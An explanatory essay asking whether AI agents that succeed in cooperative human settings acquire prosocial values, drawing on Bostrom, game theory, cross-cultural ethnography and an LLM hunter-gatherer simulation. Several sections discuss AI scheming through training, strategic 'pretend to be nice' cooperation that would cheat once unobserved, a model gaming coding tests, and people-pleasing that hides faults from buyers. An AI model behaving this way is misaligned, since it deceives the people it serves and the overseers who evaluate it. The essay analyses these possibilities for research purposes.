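# Does Success in Cooperative Human Settings Give AI Agents Prosocial Values?

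## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce text. Many of their tasks involve other people, such as selling a bicycle, booking a venue or settling a complaint. People tend to return to those who keep their word and to avoid those who cheat, so an agent that learns what succeeds among people will learn to cooperate. Researchers disagree about what else it learns. It may come to care about the people it deals with, it may cooperate only while that serves some other goal, or it may acquire cooperative habits that fail in unfamiliar situations.

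AI agents already bargain over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran among 69 of its employees. Its model, Claude, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human intervention. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. Participants' fairness ratings for individual deals were near the middle of a scale that ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such an agent.

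Suppose a bicycle dealer hires an agent like these for a year. The agent tells buyers about worn brakes, sticks to agreed prices and never invents a rival bid. Buyers come back because they trust it, so the dealer renews the contract. We can't tell from this excellent record why the agent behaves this way.

### Three explanations of one good record

The possible explanations differ on what the agent ultimately wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. One of his examples of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people file to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do care about.

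Whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on the role it plays now, not on how the agent acquired it. Bostrom describes an agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its promises. It might therefore adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Although the agent adopts this goal for an instrumental reason, the goal is final and would continue to guide the agent after there were no more deals to be made.

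The dealer's agent may have a prosocial value, which is a final goal that gives weight to the interests of others. The agent then counts a buyer's injury against a sale, whether or not anyone traces the injury to the shop. It may instead practice strategic cooperation, which means that it cooperates because, and only as long as, doing so serves some other goal, such as the dealer's revenue or its own continued use. Customers would see the same behavior in either case. The remaining possibility is a context-bound habit, a learned tendency to cooperate in familiar settings that rests on neither a prosocial value nor a calculation. Such an agent mentions worn brakes because it has learned to do so when selling bicycles.

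These states can lead to different behavior when cheating becomes safe. Suppose a buyer is about to emigrate, the frame has a hairline crack that will not show for months, and no other customer will ever hear of the sale. An agent with a prosocial value still mentions the crack. A large enough gain to someone else could outweigh the buyer's interest, though, so a single lapse does not prove that the value is missing. An agent that cooperates strategically keeps quiet if it has worked out that silence is safe and that the money helps, but it mentions the crack if it suspects that the buyer is a tester. An agent with a habit also mentions the crack, because the buyer's travel plans do not affect what it does.

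Giving an agent a chance to cheat safely in a familiar setting therefore reveals whether its cooperation is strategic, but not whether it comes from a value or a habit. To distinguish those, we have to change the setting, for example by asking an agent used to selling bicycles to divide water between farms. A prosocial value would still guide it, as far as it could see whose interests were at stake. If it had only a habit, we couldn't firmly predict what it would do. It might cheat even when cheating would certainly be discovered and leave it worse off.

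*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, makes a similar division among the motives that would do best in training. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. "Schemers" try to get through training intact because that serves some other long-term goal. "Kludges" are patchworks of narrow motives and routines, each tuned to some part of the training. Fitness-seekers and schemers would both treat a customer well as a means to an end, so their cooperation is strategic, while a kludge is closer to a bundle of context-bound habits. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that all three can behave identically in training but lead to radically different outcomes once the model is deployed. A single model can also have different motives in different settings. The December essay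 cites an experimental model that gamed its tests when it wrote code but behaved well in chat.

People have something like context-bound habits as well. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had subjects play repeated games under conditions that either did or did not support cooperation, then one-shot games with no later rounds to consider. Norms from the repeated games carried over into the one-shot games. So incentives can create a disposition that outlasts them, at least for the length of a laboratory session. Peysakhovich and Rand treat behavior in the one-shot games as a measure of "intrinsic prosociality", which suggests that it is hard to tell a new habit from a value over so short a period.

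### How a model acquires its dispositions

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of mostly human text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027's scenario about the near future of AI, describes a loop in which the model attempts a task and the training process scores the attempt, then adjusts the model to score higher.

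Pretraining matters for values because human text is full of them. A model has to learn very early what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes these concepts more likely to structure the model's motives. The essay grants that a model can understand the concepts without being motivated by them. Pretraining can also produce sociable behaviour that reflects neither concern for others nor strategy. One agent in Anthropic's market excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online.

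Reinforcement learning modifies the model that pretraining produced. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a system grab rubbish when rubbish is in view. If grabbing earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to it. In the dealer's agent, one circuit might favour telling buyers about the brakes because an injury to the buyer matters, while another might favour it because the graders mark down concealment. Both circuits produce the same sentence and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either one. This is why *From personas to intentions* raises the concern that training could improve a model's scores on tests of good conduct without changing its underlying motives.

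However, reward does not change all of a model's behavior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. In those respects, they still behave much as they did after pretraining.

### Three kinds of selection

Selection is any process that keeps or strengthens some dispositions because of the results they produce. Arguments about AI and cooperation rely on three such processes, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the others.

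Natural selection works on populations over generations. Inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring, and nobody sets the target. Training by reward changes a single model over many attempts, strengthening whatever led to a high score on a measure that developers chose. Developers and customers also choose among whole models. A company tests a model and then releases, retrains or shelves it, and customers renew or cancel their contracts. The bicycle dealer's renewal keeps an agent in use without changing anything inside it.

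Training and developers' choices can favour opposite motives. Developers might test a model by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward accepts and fails the test, although the same motive served it well throughout training, while a model that wants above all to reach customers declines. Such tests weed out crude reward-seeking, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that they may also favour competent schemers if developers cannot recognise them. Unlike natural selection or a customer, developers can examine the computations inside a model as well as its conduct, but according to the essay, such methods may not yet be robust enough to shape motives very far.

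### Why selfish players cooperate

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that ordinary exchange has the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each does best by keeping one cap and receiving the other, yet both would rather swap than stay as they are. A common choice of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

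| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

If the two meet only once, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

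In strict theory, repeating the game does not lead to cooperation if both players know which round is the last. In that round there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people rarely play like this. The argument no longer holds when nobody knows which round will be the last.

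Let *p* be the chance that another round follows the present one. The partner never forgives: it cooperates until the player first defects, and defects in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM. A player who always cooperates with such a partner can expect

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

A player who defects at once collects 5 and from then on faces a partner who always defects. The best reply is to defect as well, for 1 a round, which gives

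5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Cooperation does at least as well when 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, and so

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a 90% chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 30 and immediate defection is worth 14. At a 20% chance, defection is worth more, at 5.25 compared with 3.75 for cooperation. Defecting later doesn't change which choice is better, because as long as both players have cooperated, each new round presents the same choice as the first. In *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, the economist Georges compares constant cooperation with constant defection for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, against a partner who copies the player's last move, and also finds a threshold of one half.

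The derivation assumes that the partner notices every defection. If it notices only one in ten, a defection still brings 2 extra points at once but forfeits future cooperation only a tenth of the time, so the required chance of another round rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. Cheating becomes safe when the future with this partner is too short, or the partner too poorly informed, for the threat of losing that future to deter it.

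The algebra includes no term for concern for the partner. Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, investigated when cooperation would arise among purely self-interested players with no authority above them. Axelrod (2000) wrote that the prospect of future rounds "provides the basis for cooperation, even among egoists". The same arithmetic applies to an agent that isn't selfish in the everyday sense, such as one whose only final goal is the dealer's revenue. Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation, because when both players always defect, neither has a reason to change course alone. But purely selfish players can meet it, so cooperation by itself does not show that an agent has prosocial values.

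An experiment with people supports this. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), 278 subjects, mostly Boston-area students, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. The computer reversed one move in eight to imitate honest mistakes. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. Afterwards each subject divided $6 with a stranger from a later session, who had no say in the split, and the researchers used the amount given to measure altruism.

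When the benefit to the partner was 3, self-interested players could not sustain cooperation, and generous subjects cooperated more. At the three higher benefits, where self-interest could support cooperation, generosity did not correlate with it. If anything, selfish subjects were slightly less likely to defect all the time. Most subjects also reported that maximising their own long-term payoff mattered more to them than helping the partner or doing the right thing. Dividing $6 is a rough test of altruism, and small changes in the set-up can affect what people give, though other studies have linked such giving to charitable donations. Still, as the algebra would lead one to expect, altruism became visible only where self-interest could not sustain cooperation. The dealer's agent has spent its year in a setting where self-interest is enough to support cooperation.

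One claim is that an AI agent's success in cooperative human settings does not determine its final goals. This is in line with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The opposing claim is that an agent that learns to succeed in these settings will tend to acquire prosocial values, either because moral norms are solutions to problems of cooperation or because moral learning is part of general intelligence.

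## The case that social competence leaves values open

Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis starts by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (finding steps that lead to a given result). An agent can use this skill for any goal. The bicycle dealer's agent has to predict which buyers will haggle, plan its offers and work out what makes a stranger trust a listing, whether it ultimately cares about the buyers, the dealer's revenue or something unrelated to bicycles.

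Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent agent could have the sole final goal of calculating the digits of pi, making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Such agents seem absurd partly because the only highly intelligent beings we know are people. Bostrom thinks that human minds form a small cluster among possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury or its offspring. If its species were social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders (those who benefit from cooperation without contributing) and worry about its reputation. Bostrom writes that an artificial mind "need not care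 intrinsically about any of those things". It might still track free-riders and its own reputation, because the information is useful.

### Would a clever enough agent see that it should be good?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could be intelligent enough to learn every moral truth, including that cheating people is wrong, and still cheat them.

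Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, but Bostrom's thesis does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also plan superbly without having anything like a human belief or desire, in which case a theory of how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it.

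Bostrom also separates intelligence from richer notions of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Perhaps a fully rational agent would have to be moral, but an agent can be dangerous or useful without being fully rational. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, adds that defining "intelligent" to exclude a paperclip maximizer would not make the machine less capable.

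This defense works against anyone who builds morality into the meaning of "competence", but not against someone who claims that agents can't become good at prediction and planning without acquiring values along the way. A definition can't settle that claim, because it is about how minds develop.

Bostrom admits some weak constraints on how intelligence and motives can combine. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither constraint rules out a socially skilled agent that is indifferent to people, because indifference takes up no memory and gives the agent no reason to make itself less capable.

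### From imaginary agents to buildable ones

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He says Bostrom's version is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He sets these aside, along with goals too complicated to use, such as one that the agent would need twenty years to look up. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

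Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. Any measurable goal can supply the signal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and share its goal. If it would succeed, such a machine is physically possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who disagrees has to say that for some goal, every attempt to build such a machine must fail, including every possible course of reinforcement learning and a million years of work by a determined human society.

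Armstrong next considers machines of roughly human ability that people could build. If programmers write the goal as a separate component, they can replace it. Neural networks have no such component, so Armstrong turns to the range of human motives, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers. He thinks we could probably build an AI with any goal that a person has had. He widens the range by imagining a system in which one part sets tasks and rewards or punishes the rest, much as an employer does. People design weapons or write press releases they disagree with because they want the wage. A shop assistant can be charming to customers all day for the same reason.

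Finally, Armstrong considers superhuman machines, where the thesis looks most vulnerable because whatever process produces such a machine might always lead to the same few goals. He replies that builders who wanted some other goal would notice the drift and work to prevent it. He also imagines an Oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An ordinary agent with any goal could ask it what each option would lead to, then choose the one that best served that goal. Together they would amount to a superhuman agent with that goal. An Oracle that could predict how customers would react to a sales pitch would be as useful to a swindler as to an honest dealer.

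Armstrong accepts that these arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents we could build, but do not prove it. They also mostly concern what builders could achieve if they aimed at a strange goal, which real developers usually don't. Armstrong expects that a team might train an AI through contact with particular people, or on certain ethical principles, and that such methods would target a narrow range of goals. He concludes that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not supply good goals.

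### Why an indifferent agent would learn to cooperate

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a general explanation for why an agent with almost any final goal might have good manners. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation, protecting one's final goals from change, improving one's reasoning, and acquiring technology and resources. Armstrong adds the ability to cooperate with agents of similar power, including the negotiating, threatening and cajoling that this involves.

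Suppose the dealer's agent cares only about calculating digits of pi. It needs computing time for many years, so it needs to stay in use. The dealer will replace it if buyers complain, which gives it reason to learn what buyers notice and what they resent. It would lose sales if buyers discovered a broken promise, so it keeps its promises as long as someone might check. It might also disclose a fault that no buyer had asked about, because a good reputation brings more work and wider access. Arbital includes "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the strategies open to a paperclip maximizer. An agent that can judge when this strategy serves its goal does at least as well in practice as one that is nice for its own sake.

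Such cooperation lasts only as long as the reasons for it. Bostrom imagines an agent that serves human welfare because that is the best way to get more digits of pi. If it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". The dealer reaches the equivalent point with the emigrating buyer and the cracked frame. Bostrom makes an exception for agents whose goals others can inspect, since they may gain by actually adopting a trustworthy goal.

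Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that wanted revenue but also cared somewhat about buyers might disclose the crack even if it saw that hiding it would make more money. We can therefore infer little from an agent's instrumental reasons about whether it will cheat unless we know what else it values. This weakens the argument Thorstad is targeting, that advanced AI will seize power, but an agent indifferent to others still has good reason to behave well while people are watching.

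Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that the model understood and responded to competing aims. The refusal is good evidence of understanding, but an agent that cared only about pi and had a reputation to protect would give the same answer.

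Even for a single-minded agent, instrumental convergence allows only loose predictions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents that choose whatever best serves their final goals, and draws those goals at random to represent our ignorance of them. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. In many situations, however, we can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know what the agent wants. The predictions become firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A shop agent has no such chance, so we can expect it to protect its reputation but can't predict how it will handle a particular refund.

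A calculation with invented figures shows how little we can learn from a clean record. Suppose an agent with a prosocial value has a 95% chance of finishing the year without a complaint, and a strategic agent has a 90% chance. If we initially think the two are equally likely, a clean record raises the probability of a prosocial value from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. If we start at 80%, it rises to about 81%. The final probability depends almost entirely on the initial one, which should be based on what we know about how developers make such agents.

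### Possible, easy or likely

People who call intelligence and values "orthogonal" may mean that a highly intelligent agent with no concern for others is possible, easy to build, or likely to result from ordinary training. Bostrom and Armstrong argue that such an agent is possible. If they are right, developers can fail to build a kind agent, and the agent will not correct their mistake just because it is intelligent.

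Bostrom notes that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. He does think that a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build in than human values. This made sense when researchers imagined programmers writing an agent's goal as a formula. But *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* points out that machine learning does not work this way. Nobody can simply write "calculate pi" into a language model as its final goal, so we can infer little about how easily a model would acquire a goal from how simple it is on paper.

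Arbital distinguishes a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent that wants paperclips need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. This claim about how well the finished agent would think also has critics. In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called 99% confidence "way too high". He suspected that if the thesis failed, it would be more likely to rule out human values than paperclips as an agent's goal, so its failure might be bad news. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would require an impractical amount of resources, so real systems will tend to suit some purposes better than others.

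A kind of mind can be possible, or even easy to build, without being a likely result of training. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Even if almost every way of putting together a car leaves out the steering wheel, we learn very little from that about the cars people build. Garfinkel argues that proponents of the thesis have moved from possible minds to likely ones by also assuming that making a system capable and giving it goals are independent processes.

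Whether an AI system's abilities and goals are independent depends on how it is built. Some game-playing programs search through possible moves and score the outcomes. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search becomes very good at losing. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was less adaptable because its designers had built in many rules of thumb that helped only with winning at chess. In most machine learning, the data and the performance measure shape abilities and goals together. Language models may be closer to the game-playing search if pretraining supplies most of their abilities and later training supplies most of their goals. The essay treats this as an open empirical question.

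The dispute about cooperative training depends on the same question. Perhaps the dealer's agent learned to understand people in pretraining, and later rewards only taught it to use that skill. The skill could then serve whatever goals those rewards favored. Or learning to understand people may itself affect what an agent wants, in which case social skill would be some evidence of prosocial values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests, for example, that it might be impossible, or much harder, to model social behavior without some genuine sense of social responsibility. The essay adds that the great majority of developers want AI whose motives are compatible with human interests, and may succeed if such motives are not much harder to produce than others. It takes no view on how likely these possibilities are, but argues that claims about which minds could exist have almost no bearing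 on the matter.

Readers easily confuse the claims. In a small poll reported in the essay, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, but the distinction between the claims is important because every combination of intelligence and goals could be possible even if nearly all the agents that developers actually trained turned out kind, or nearly all indifferent.

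### Forecasting values by inheritance

Bostrom thinks we can sometimes predict an AI's goals. If designers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, we can forecast its behavior from their intentions. He also describes "predictability through inheritance". If engineers copied a particular person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, the copy might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them as its abilities grew. A copy of a considerate shopkeeper would then be a reasonable choice to sell bicycles, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt its values.

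Language models have a looser connection to people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a buyer who haggles with the agent is dealing with something like a character in a story, and what we know about human characters should help us predict what it will do.

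A brain copy, however, would reproduce the mechanism behind a person's conduct, while a language model learns from what people wrote and may reproduce it through a different mechanism. That writing includes swindlers as well as honest shopkeepers. If the persona account is right, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and predicting its values requires knowing which one post-training selects and how consistently the model stays with it.

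*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. An intelligence without such values would face the frame problem. Any real situation has far more possible consequences than a computer could evaluate, so an agent needs some sense of what is relevant. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to know what matters to people, but a weaker reason to expect it to care, since a successful swindler also knows what matters to the victim. Heylighen thinks that language models take their goals from users' prompts, and that the real challenge is to ensure that the models apply the ethical values they have learned.

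Others disagree about how much it helps that AIs learn from human text. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* sees this as some reason to expect human-like motives, but finds it plausible that a model's motives will remain strange in important ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider whether learning from human data gives an AI a better chance of caring about what people care about, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the effect to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors, which makes success vastly more likely but still astronomically unlikely. They think some drives distantly related to kindness might survive in a superintelligence, but that caring about people in exactly the right way is a very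 small target.

Much of this disagreement is about how precise an AI's concern for people has to be. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence that reshapes the world to suit its goals, where a small error in those goals could be disastrous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants the danger in that case but argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects harmful options in the situations it actually meets. An odd, approximate aversion to hurting buyers might be enough to make the dealer's agent mention the crack, but it would be a poor basis for giving that agent control over everyone's future.

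## The case that moral norms are solutions to cooperation problems

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. People who live together have to share food, settle quarrels and deal with cheats, and they came to regard the behavior that solves these problems as good. If this is right, an artificial agent that has to get along with others might arrive at some of the same norms, because it faces some of the same problems.

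### What makes cooperation pay

Researchers have found several reasons why helping others can survive natural selection, even though the helper gives something up. To compare these reasons, let *c* be what the helper loses and *b* what the recipient gains.

In kin selection, a gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it. This requires *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the recipient's gain in reproduction, and *c* is the helper's loss. The value of *r* is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If the recipient gains three times what the helper loses, selection therefore favors helping a full sibling but not a first cousin.

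Reciprocity works between partners who meet repeatedly, related or not. In these terms, the condition for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is *pb* > *c*, where *p* is again the chance of another round. Reputation extends this to strangers, because people who hear about a good deed may reward it even if the recipient never can. In the simplest case this requires *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the next partner has heard about the deed. For the bicycle dealer's agent, *q* is high on a website with customer reviews and close to zero when the buyer is about to emigrate.

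Punishment deters cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the gain and somebody is willing to take on the burden of imposing it. In a comment published alongside the study, the economist Herbert Gintis argues that weapons made punishment easier for early humans. Once any man could kill any other who was asleep, a group could restrain even its strongest member, and leaders had to persuade people instead of dominating them.

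Cultural group selection can spread norms that help a group's members work together, because groups with such norms may grow, conquer their neighbors or be copied by them. It favors cooperation only if groups stay different from one another and the advantage to a cooperative group outweighs what its cooperators lose to cheats within it.

### Seven problems and seven kinds of morality

Earlier accounts of morality as cooperation focused on family and reciprocity. Curry and colleagues use game theory to identify further cooperation problems, each with its own solution. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behavior as good. The last column shows the number of societies, out of 60, in which the researchers found evidence that people regard each behavior as good.

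| Behavior | Problem it helps to solve | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Getting help to relatives, who share one's genes | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordination, where all gain by acting together but must settle on how | 44 |
| Returning favors | A social dilemma, where free-riders can take the benefit without paying | 43 |
| Being brave | A contest over a resource, which a show of strength can settle | 32 |
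| Deferring to superiors | The same contest, seen from the side that gives way | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Bargaining over something that the parties can split | 9 |
| Respecting property | A conflict that ends if others leave a thing with whoever had it first | 54 |

Bravery and deference can be cooperative behaviors because they help rivals avoid a fight. If two rivals can judge which of them is stronger and the weaker one withdraws, neither gets hurt, so both are better off than if they had fought.

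The theory also predicts that when these values conflict, people will condemn a form of cooperation only if it interferes with a larger one. For example, thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank are cooperating at the expense of everyone who relies on the bank. People may admire an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime, because she puts cooperation in the wider society ahead of cooperation with her boss.

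### The evidence from 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the main prediction using the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one professional ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published over 300 years.

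Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The coders settled their differences by discussion and identified 962 moral judgments, all but one of them positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

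No society in the sample regarded any of the seven behaviors as bad overall, which is good evidence against the view that moral rules vary without limit. But the figure of 961 out of 962 makes the result look more precise than it is. The coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgment, so a paragraph could count as support for the theory even if it recorded no one's opinion. The coders also had low agreement about fairness at first, because the third coder had included ordinary sharing. The researchers excluded sharing unless it settled or prevented a dispute, which helps explain why they found fairness in only nine societies.

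Ethnographers had not collected this material to test the theory and may have left many values unrecorded. Curry and colleagues found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and they tended to find more in societies with more text. They could not measure how strongly people held each value from these records, but their impression was that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before the group and others doing the reverse. Societies that share the same values can therefore still make very different decisions.

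Critics doubt that cooperation explains all of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another of the published comments, points out that people everywhere also moralize about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the Indian taboo on killing cows, which they say has left both people and cattle starving, and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents deals that would benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues reply that the cow may stand for family or group identity, deserve gratitude for what it provides, or signal wealth. With so many explanations available, it is hard to think of a rule the theory could not accommodate. But the argument about AI depends only on the norms against cheating, theft and violence, where the link to cooperation is much clearer.

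### From people to artificial agents

One artificial agent might want to make paperclips, another to earn a profit and a third to protect wildlife. Although their goals differ, each will achieve more if the others don't rob or destroy it, so they have reason to agree on a moral code that limits what each may do in pursuit of its goal. To decide whether an action should be allowed, an agent can ask what would happen if everyone were free to do it. Theft fails this test because nobody could safely own or trade anything if everyone were free to steal. The code would also need enforcement, because free-riders could otherwise exploit those who followed it. Supporters of this argument hope that researchers could experiment with simple agents to find out which codes work best and improve them step by step.

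This is a good argument for expecting norms, but the norms don't change any agent's final goal. The first agent still wants only paperclips. It cooperates strategically, following the code because the others would otherwise unite against it.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes how AI might acquire moral values of its own. She compares this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits because they face similar conditions, as sharks and dolphins both developed streamlined bodies. A group whose members freely kill each other is likely to die out, so any social species will probably develop a rule against it. An AI could absorb such norms from human writing and later training, or adopt them because doing so is rational. She adds that the AI must live among agents for whom "cooperation remains mutually beneficial". The argument therefore depends on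 people continuing to have something to offer AI agents, which may change if those agents become much more powerful than people.

Heylighen also reasons from evolution but concludes that language models have "acquired preferences" instead of "inherent values". Living things have to keep themselves going and compete for resources, so natural selection made them selfish and gave many social animals a drive for dominance. AI systems have no such history. People keep the systems that are useful to them, which favors pleasing users over exploiting them.

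On this view, the dealer's agent learned human norms without having to solve the problems that produced them. It may have little selfishness for those norms to restrain, but its cooperation may favor whoever its training taught it to please. Heylighen warns that chatbots can be so eager to please that they encourage users' delusions. An agent eager to please the dealer might likewise fail to tell a buyer about a cracked frame.

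### A simulated band of hunter-gatherers

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a small prehistoric society to investigate which moral dispositions would survive. Each agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and received one of four moral types in its instructions. Universal agents helped everyone and harmed nobody, even those who exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who helped in return, and kin-focused agents cared only about their families. Selfish agents cared about nobody else and did not look after their offspring.

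The agents needed food to stay alive. They could gather plants safely or hunt animals, which was more dangerous but more rewarding, and easier in a group. They could also talk, share food, rob and fight. Offspring always inherited their parents' moral type. Every run began with two agents of each type, and the researchers recorded which types still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive. In the basic setting, food was plentiful, agents could see each other's types, and they had two rounds of communication before each action. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions.

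| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the basic setting. They benefited from the universal agents' help while putting their own surplus into their families, and a large enough family could support itself. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents did slightly better than universal ones because they shared with partners and excluded free-riders. Selfish agents saw each other as rivals and attacked first. When agents could not see each other's moral types, universal agents survived in every run. They did not need to work out whom to trust, and others had little reason to mistake them for enemies.

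Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable. The totals support this only weakly. Universal agents survived 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents 10, kin-focused agents 8 and selfish agents 4. Most settings had only four runs, so a difference between agent types can rest on a single run. In the basic setting, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones.

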